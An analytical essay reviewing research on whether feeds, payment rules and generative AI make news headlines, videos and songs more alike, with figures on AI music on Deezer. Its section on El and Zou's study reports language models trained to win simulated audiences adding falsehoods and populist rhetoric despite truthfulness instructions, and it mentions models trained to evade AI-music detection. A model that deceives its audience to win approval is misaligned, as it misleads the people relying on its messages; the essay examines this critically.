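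The biggest difficulty in imagining a world without TikTok is deciding what would replace it. Reels and Shorts would still exist, with many of the same videos and perhaps the same pressure to keep up. After India banned TikTok, people spent far more time on Meta's apps. Students who imagine getting their free time back might instead find their friends on Instagram, and removing TikTok would then help them much less than they expect. Removing every short-video feed at once might help more, but we can't estimate how much from people's views about one app.

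A trap of this kind also limits how much competition can help users. A rival with a healthier feed will struggle to attract people whose friends stay on their current platform. A rival that copies the popular format and offers the same videos may attract users more easily, but leaves them in much the same position.

In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over its addictive design. If regulators required only TikTok to make its feed easier to leave, people would probably spend some of the time they saved on Reels and Shorts.

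## Whether news, music and video have grown more alike

The short-video feeds on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok now look alike, but the videos in them can still differ. Content can grow more alike in topic, format, style or wording, and a change in one of these is weak evidence of a change in the others. If every comedian on YouTube started making one-minute videos, each about a different town, their formats would become more alike while their topics became more varied.

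| What can converge | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Topic | Keywords that creators attach to videos, or software that groups articles about the same event |
| Format | Length of headlines, songs and videos |
| Style | Grammar and emotional tone of headlines, or the pitch, rhythm and timbre of songs |
| Wording | Passages of identical text |

Most studies track an average, which can change without the works becoming more alike. If three songs last three, four and five minutes and each loses a minute, they are all shorter but their lengths differ as much as before. To show that songs have become more alike, a researcher has to find that the differences between them have shrunk.

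### Longer and gloomier headlines

*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia and covered roughly two decades. The rest came from news sites in 20 countries and date from 2010 onward.

Headlines grew by about five words over two decades. They became more likely to contain a verb, a pronoun or a word such as "why", and more likely to be negative. In 2000, about half of The New York Times's headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", a form that has since become much less common. On many measures, headlines moved away from the style of scientific paper titles and towards that of Upworthy, a site known for clickbait. Upworthy's articles flooded Facebook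 in 2013, when the feed favoured clicks, and its business faltered after Facebook gave more weight to other kinds of engagement.

The trends were similar in outlets of higher and lower quality, and in different sections of The New York Times. But outlets can change in the same direction without becoming more alike, and the study's regressions track averages, not the gaps between outlets. Negative headlines increased more in right-leaning outlets than in others, so some outlets may have become less alike in tone.

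Ranking is only one possible cause. Space costs almost nothing online, which may be why The New York Times's articles grew longer too. Journalists also imitate each other, and written language in general may have become chattier. Nickl and colleagues cite a study in which journalists made headlines longer when they rewrote them for the web, although the extra length didn't attract more clicks.

A general change in written English is a less convincing explanation for the gloomier tone, because the titles of scientific papers became more positive over the same period. Negativity also attracts readers. In Upworthy's tests, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, according to PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption*. But a newspaper can learn this without a feed by testing two headlines on its home page, as The New York Times does.

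Shen's comparison of print and online headlines is better evidence about ranking, and it suggests that Facebook's ranking affected slant more than negativity.

### How much online news is copied

In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2020) studied the wording of about 2.5 million documents that French news outlets and agencies published online in 2013. Their software grouped articles with similar vocabulary into 25,215 news events. Within each event, it searched for passages of at least 100 characters that had appeared in an earlier article.

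Only 32.6% of the text in articles about these events was original, so each original passage appeared about three times on average. Half of the articles were less than 14% original. Outlets that published quickly copied more, with originality averaging about 26% for the fastest articles and 40% for the slowest.

These figures make French news look more uniform than it was. Much of the copied text came from news agencies, which sell their reports for other outlets to reuse. Excluding agency text, Cagé and colleagues put the average copying rate at 16%, though their software couldn't detect rewording. Articles that didn't belong to any event, many of them local news, made up 60% of all text. If all of that text was original, about 73% of everything published was original.

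The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether copying was increasing. It also doesn't show that ranking caused the copying, since newspapers printed agency reports long before feeds existed. Outlets that want to publish within minutes have a reason to copy whether or not readers find them through a feed.

Audiences gave outlets some reason to be original. Cagé and colleagues compared articles about the same event, allowing for differences between outlets, and found that an article with 50 percentage points more original text got about 40% more shares on Facebook and 17% more on Twitter. They estimate that original text accounted for between 45% and 61% of what people read, well above its share of what outlets published. The data can't establish whether readers preferred original articles or Facebook's ranking showed those articles to more people.

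### Longer YouTube videos on less popular topics

On YouTube, a change in advertising options made creators' topics less alike but their video lengths more alike. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, studied a rule that allowed one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. Many creators didn't know about the rule until November 2015, when YouTube launched a tool that made the option of adding more breaks obvious.

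A creator whose videos usually lasted nine minutes could reach the threshold more easily than one who made three-minute videos. Because neither had chosen that length with the rule in mind, Kerkhof could use the difference to estimate how being able to show more ads affected creators' topics, separately from how much each creator cared about money. The main analysis covers 10,599 German channels between 2013 and January 2017.

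The paper counts a video as mainstream if at least one of its keywords was in the top 1% by views for that category and month. About 45% of videos initially met this definition. For creators who extended their videos because the threshold was within reach, being able to run more ads reduced the chance that a video was mainstream by about 20 percentage points, mostly because they added videos on other topics. They uploaded about two more videos a month, while their number of mainstream videos fell by only 0.15.

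Kerkhof's explanation is the one d'Aspremont and colleagues gave for shops, with advertising breaks in place of prices. A creator in a niche is harder to replace, so adding a break is less likely to drive viewers away than it would be for a creator with many rivals on the same topic. Two findings support this explanation. Only channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had more advertising income to gain, changed their topics. Comments came from a smaller group of people, which suggests that viewers switched between channels less.

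Sun and Zhu found the opposite in 2013. When a Chinese blogging platform began sharing advertising revenue with its bloggers, they moved towards popular topics. The advertisements didn't intrude on readers, so they didn't act like a price, and the bloggers had a reason to seek the largest audience, as Hotelling's sellers did.

Topics became more varied, but video lengths bunched just above ten minutes. The longer format might explain some of the change in topics, because a subject that fills four minutes may not fill ten. Keywords are also an imperfect measure of topic, since creators choose them and can relabel similar videos. The study is evidence about how creators respond to pay, but it doesn't isolate the effect of YouTube's recommendations.

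Across the platform as a whole, keywords became more varied but also more concentrated. Kerkhof compared all active German channels in the 15 months before the new tool with the 15 months from its launch. The number of different keywords rose by 92%, while the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword appears in equally many videos and approaches 1 when a few keywords dominate, rose from 0.848 to 0.862. New creators were joining throughout, so the advertising rule may have had little to do with either change.

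These data predate TikTok's arrival in the United States and YouTube Shorts. Short-video feeds usually place advertisements between videos, so no single creator controls how many a viewer sees. Creators on these feeds therefore lack the reason Kerkhof gives for avoiding a crowded topic, and in this respect they are closer to the Chinese bloggers.

### Why songs got shorter

Spotify's payment rule also favours shorter songs. A play earns royalties once it passes 30 seconds, and it earns the same amount however long the song is. An hour of four-minute songs produces 15 paid plays, while an hour of two-and-a-half-minute songs produces 24. Since Spotify divides revenue by each song's share of plays, the shorter songs earn 60% more per hour of listening.

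Songs have become shorter. Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, estimates that the introduction of streaming and recommendation systems coincided with a 40-second drop in the average length of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Chartmetric's *Why Songs Seem Shorter* reports that songs shortened by at least 17 seconds between 2018 and 2024, with the largest drop, 29 seconds, in hip-hop and Latin music.

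But songs began getting shorter well before streaming. According to Statista's *The Shorter the Song, the Sweeter the Stream?*, the average length in a sample of 160,000 songs on Spotify fell from 4 minutes 19 seconds for songs released in 1990 to 3 minutes 17 seconds for those released in 2020. Songs from 1930 were about as short as those from 2020. Old songs still available on Spotify may not be typical of their time, but the pattern suggests that fashion and recording technology matter too.

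*Catering to the Impatient Digital Listener*, a 2024 study, also casts doubt on a large Spotify effect. It compared top-ten Billboard songs from 1986 to 2020 with top-ten Spotify songs from 2016 to 2020 on five features, including tempo, total length and the time before the singing starts. The long-term trend towards faster-moving songs mostly continued, but there was only weak evidence that Spotify had added to it.

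Schnidman tries to separate the effects of ranking from those of the payment rule with a model of listeners, Spotify and record companies. The model uses listening sessions from summer 2018 and data on songs that reached Spotify's American top 200 between 2017 and 2021. In the model, record companies release a song if they expect it to earn more than it costs. Listeners were more likely to keep playing longer songs, but the recommendation system was more likely to select shorter ones. This may be because the system reportedly favors songs that people finish.

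When the model replaces Spotify's recommendations with random ones, the songs it predicts companies would release are 8 seconds longer on average. By that measure, ranking would account for about a fifth of the 40-second drop in song length on the Hot 100, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different charts and methods. The model may also miss changes that artists make while writing, because it represents companies choosing which songs to release. A modest effect is plausible, since algorithmic playlists and radio supplied only about 14% of the listening in the sample.

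Schnidman's estimate and Shen's headline study come closest to isolating the effect of ranking. Shen's study has the advantage of using an actual change in Facebook's ranking, whereas Schnidman had to simulate one. Both find that ranking changed what producers released, but neither shows that it explains most of the change in the industry it covers.

### Do songs sound more alike?

Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, examined more than fifty years of recordings. They found that songs had come to use a narrower range of pitch changes and more uniform timbre, the quality that makes a guitar sound different from a trumpet. Recordings had also become louder. Streaming recommendations can't have caused most of these changes, because most of the period studied came before streaming was dominant.

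*Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (2019) tests convergence more directly by measuring how much each Hot 100 song differed from other hits of the same year. Differences in pitch and rhythm stayed roughly constant over time, while differences in timbre shrank and then recovered. Hits can therefore change a lot between decades without becoming more alike.

*Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025) found that newer genres are simpler and more homogeneous than older ones, and that even classical music and jazz have become less complex. It links the new genres to online sharing and to people no longer needing specialist training to compose. If beginners write simpler music, average complexity could fall even if trained composers changed nothing.

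Songs that resemble other songs seem to be more popular on streaming services. *Unique in what sense?* (2022) found this pattern in lyrics and sound, and suggested that playlists built from similar songs might be one reason. If so, musicians would have an incentive to imitate, but the correlation could also exist because listeners like familiar sounds.

### More works, and what people hear

Listeners now have far more songs to choose from, even if typical songs have become more alike. *Is it getting harder to make a hit?* (2024) cites reports that people upload more than 100,000 songs to Spotify every day. Most will find few listeners, but cheap distribution can be valuable because nobody knows in advance which songs people will love.

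Suppose a record company can afford to release only one of three songs. Releasing the other two adds little if the company can identify the best song, but if it has to guess, it will miss the best one two thirds of the time. Aguiar and Waldfogel modelled this in 2018. According to Schnidman's summary of their results, tripling the number of available songs benefits listeners nearly 20 times as much when companies predict quality imperfectly as when they predict it perfectly.

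Not every company took more chances when distribution became cheaper. Schnidman also cites work by Benner and Waldfogel, who found that after music went digital, the major labels released fewer albums and relied more on artists who had already succeeded, while independent labels released more albums.

Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, in *Changing Their Tunes*, followed individuals across several music services and found that those who took up streaming listened to much more music, and a wider range of it, in their first months of streaming. Listeners' tastes could still have become more like one another's. If ten friends with different tastes all add the same five artists to their playlists, each friend hears more variety, but the playlists become more alike.

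Chart data don't clearly show that music has grown more alike. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) counted how many different albums appeared on the charts each year. The American album chart had been growing more diverse, but the trend reversed after Billboard began counting streams in 2014–15. The new counting method could explain this by itself. A purchase counts only once, but streams count each time people listen, so an old favourite can stay on the chart for as long as people play it. The German chart showed no similar reversal.

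Less variety doesn't necessarily leave listeners worse off. Schnidman concludes that Spotify's recommendations made music less varied overall but brought more songs to market. In the paper's model, random recommendations would lower consumer welfare by about 2%, and recommending songs by popularity alone would lower it by about 5%. Schnidman infers what listeners value from whether they skip a song early, so these estimates depend on treating engagement as a measure of welfare.

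## Language models as competing producers

Language models and music generators can produce an article or a song for almost nothing. Lower costs won't necessarily make content more alike. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, specialisation depends on how steeply costs rise with quality, not on how high costs are. The bigger change may be that developers can train a model directly to produce whatever a ranking system or an audience rewards.

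### Copying the winner

In 2017, Raifer and colleagues ran the first controlled ranking contests, in which students wrote documents to rank highly for a search query. After each round, the students saw the ranking and each other's documents, then revised their own. They didn't know the ranking formula, so past winners were their only clue to how it worked. Many copied from those winners, and the researchers showed that this strategy leads to an equilibrium.

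*Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) entered a bot in live ranking contests against students, and *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) let students use AI tools in some of its contests. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with language models. Its simulator gives each model a query, its current document and the results of recent rounds, and prompts it to write a revision that will rank higher. The researchers compared contests between four copies of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, with an earlier student contest that used the same ranking formula.

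| | Students | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 7 | 30 |
| Different documents (out of 4) after seven rounds | 3.8 | 3.6–3.75 |
| Quality of top document (0 to 3) | 2.05–2.15 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Top author's wins, relative to an even split | 2.62 | 1.4 |

The models' documents were better written than the students' but more alike. The difference in outright copying was small and may not reflect strategy. All four authors in a model contest were the same model with different personas, such as an editor or an English teacher, so they might have written similar documents anyway. The student contests also appear to have penalised copying.

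Gemma 2, a model from Google, copied more. In contests between five instances of Gemma, eventually only about half of the documents were distinct. The choice of model affected the contests more than the choice of ranking formula did. Telling Llama not to copy produced more distinct documents, but they were less relevant and of lower quality in most rounds.

Luck alone would produce some of the unevenness in the last row of the table. If each round's winner were drawn at random, the top author would score about 1.8 over seven rounds and 1.4 over thirty. The students' contests therefore often had an author who was better than the rest, while the models' wins look like chance. Companies that all use the same model might likewise struggle to stay ahead of one another.

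These results are compatible with Raghavan's model, in which competition gives AI users a reason to produce different things because those who make the same thing have to share the reward. In a ranking contest, a slightly improved copy of the winner can take first place outright.

### Training a model to win

Mordo and colleagues' models learned only from the past rounds in their prompts. *RLRF* (2025) instead trained models on a ranking system's feedback, and the trained models beat the prompted ones. Earlier work had found that prompted models could match human authors in a single round.

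El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at what such training does to honesty. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate, and posting about a news story. The training worked like this:

1. The model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and wrote two messages based on it.
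2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different life stories, gave their thoughts on the messages and picked one.
3. The researchers trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought.

They then tested the trained models against the originals on material the models hadn't seen. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and flagged falsehoods and other problems. The table shows results for models trained with the second version of the training, which won more often on average.

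| Task | Model | Choices won against the original | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The models did this even though they had been instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric also increased, from 27% to 30% of Qwen's campaign messages and from 23% to 25% of Llama's.

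The abstract's figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% and leaves out Llama, whose disinformation fell. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another, so no single model showed those trade-offs. Llama's rise in flagged sales pitches could also be noise. GPT-4o judged the original model's pitches three times and flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of them, while the trained model's average was only 2.6%.

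Deception also can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. Even if every flagged pitch had won, those pitches would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to its win rate, and the actual gain was 5.9. The rest must have come from pitches that GPT-4o didn't flag, though some of these may have contained exaggerations it missed. The falsehoods therefore look more like a side effect of the training than the reason it worked.

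### Would real audiences reward deception?

The simulated audience had little chance to punish a lie, because it saw the messages but not the source material and never used the watch case. Real customers can return a product or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that people's outside knowledge might discourage fabrication. But real people often can't check a claim either, especially in a feed where they spend a few seconds on each post.

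The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated people. When they replaced the life stories with details such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The researchers measured five types of harm in two models, each trained in two ways. Of these 20 measurements, 18 rose when the audience was described with life stories and 13 rose when it was described with demographic details.

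El and Zou tested one result on real people, who compared pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But the test doesn't show that people preferred the false claims, or that training on human choices would have produced as many false claims.

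A better experiment would train models on the choices of real people who experience the consequences, such as customers who receive the product. Independent checkers would count the falsehoods. The experiment would also need a control model trained on messages picked at random, because any further training might make a model's messages less faithful to their source. If falsehoods rose just as much in the control, competition wouldn't be the cause.

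Each model in the experiment also improved by competing only against its own drafts, so we don't know what would happen if several companies' models kept adapting to one another. Developers can block some training of this kind. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election data, but the researchers report no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media engagement.

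### When human creators stay in the market

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models people who can either make content themselves or use AI for free. Creators split an audience in proportion to how much content they produce, adjusted for quality. The AI learns from human work, so its output grows with the total amount humans produce.

In a simple case, four creators compete for an audience worth 100. Two of them spend 1 to make each unit of content, and the other two spend 1.5. Without AI, the efficient pair earn 16 each after costs, and the less efficient pair earn 1 each. Suppose AI lets a creator produce a tenth as much as all the creators who don't use it make together. The less efficient pair switch to AI and earn 8.3 each. The efficient pair keep making their own content and earn 20.8 each, more than before, because the other two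 compete less strongly with AI than they did when they made their own content. Total human output falls from 60 units to 42.

The efficient pair have no reason to switch unless an AI user can produce more than about 30% of what the humans make together. Yao and colleagues prove more generally that there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs use AI and the most efficient don't. The share who use AI grows as AI improves or as more creators compete for the same audience. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, all but a few very efficient creators use AI. In simulations, those few sometimes earned more than the AI users.

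When creators work on several topics, the market may never settle. In one example, creator A starts using AI, so creator B makes less content. A's AI then has less human work to learn from, so A goes back to making content by hand. That gives B a reason to try AI, and the same steps repeat with the roles swapped.

This model probably overstates how well human creators would do, for two reasons. It assumes that the AI gets worse as soon as people make less, but a real model can keep using what it learned from decades of older work. It also limits how much content each AI user adds, while a real user can upload thousands of songs. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) presents a more pessimistic model. For some kinds of content, it predicts that people will eventually stop creating on each topic and can at best delay that moment while earning what they can.

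### How much AI music people hear

The most detailed public figures come from Deezer, a French music streaming service that since January 2025 has run software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. The table combines figures from Deezer's announcement, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), with earlier ones from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* and Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions*.

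| Date | AI share of daily uploads | AI tracks per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10% | |
| Spring 2025 | 18% | About 20,000 |
| January 2026 | 39% | 60,000 |
| April 2026 | 44% | Nearly 75,000 |
| June 2026 | Over 50% at peak | About 90,000 |

These figures imply that other uploads have stayed at roughly 90,000 to 95,000 a day since spring 2025. So far, therefore, AI tracks have added to human music on Deezer rather than replacing it. Some of the other tracks may also have been made partly with AI, and upload counts don't show whether musicians are earning less.

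AI tracks account for 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer leaves AI music out of recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share doesn't show that listeners dislike it. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of participants couldn't tell which was which.

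AI music does reach people on other services. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is a low threshold, but 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if they see AI music as a problem.

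### Paying for fake listeners

Most of these uploads don't seem to be competing for an audience. Because streaming services usually pay by share of plays, fake plays can take money from real musicians, as the law firm Venable (2026) points out. Suppose a service divides $1 million among tracks with 100 million plays in total. Someone who adds a million fake plays collects about $9,900, even if nobody hears the music. Generating tracks cheaply lets fraudsters spread fake plays over many songs, which presumably makes the fraud harder to spot.

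Removing AI tracks from recommendations does little to stop streaming fraud, since fraudsters generate the plays themselves. Deezer does this, but it also refuses to pay for fake plays, which addresses the fraud directly. In July 2026, it said it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. By August, it had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*), and it planned to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of the year.

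Excluding AI music regardless of quality gives honest musicians a reason to avoid fully AI-generated tracks, but it also rewards anyone who can disguise them. Deezer says its software wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks and misses about two in 1,000 AI ones. Those rates may not last if producers train their models to avoid detection, much as El and Zou trained theirs to please an audience.

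### When there are too many videos to test

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made reducing low-quality AI videos a priority for 2026 but also promised to support good ones, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). C21Media's *YouTube CEO Neal Mohan admits rise of ‘AI slop’* reports that the company planned to use its existing systems for spam and clickbait. YouTube also supplies AI tools to creators. More than a million channels used them each day in December 2025, according to eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority* (2026), though this figure doesn't measure their share of uploads or viewing.

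Judging videos by quality becomes harder as their number grows. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes a wave of explainer videos that people made by asking a language model to write a program that draws every frame. Zou's team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video. They can now make three to five a day, or about twenty without careful checks.

Platforms often test a new video on a small group of viewers and show it to more people if it does well. Suppose 90% of good videos pass the test and 10% of mediocre ones do. If 5% of new videos are good, about a third of those that pass are good. If only 0.05% of new videos are good, fewer than one in 200 of those that pass are good, although the test is just as accurate.

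The test also gets less accurate as the number of videos grows, because viewers have limited time for untested ones. Zou and Xu simulated three rounds of testing with a fixed number of test views. When the extra videos were ordinary mass-produced content, tripling the total made little difference, but with ten times as many videos, only 12% of those that reached the top were good. When producers designed the extra videos to pass the tests, tripling the total was enough to reduce that share to 7%.

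The numbers are illustrative, and the point where selection breaks down moved a lot when the researchers changed their assumptions. Real platforms can also judge a video by its content and its creator's record before anyone watches it. But relying on past success protects established creators at the expense of newcomers, and Zou and Xu expect platforms to protect them in this way. Another option is to limit uploads, as Amazon did in 2023 when it restricted each self-publishing account to three new books a day.

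A platform could also generate all the videos in its feed and become the only producer. That would remove some of the losses from competition between creators. In the example with eight sports fans and two travel fans, the platform could make a travel video for almost nothing, even if no independent creator found it worthwhile. It would also have more reason than a creator in a shared feed to avoid driving users away with clickbait. But it could tune every video to keep people watching, and if users' time is scarce, competition with other platforms would give it a reason to do so.
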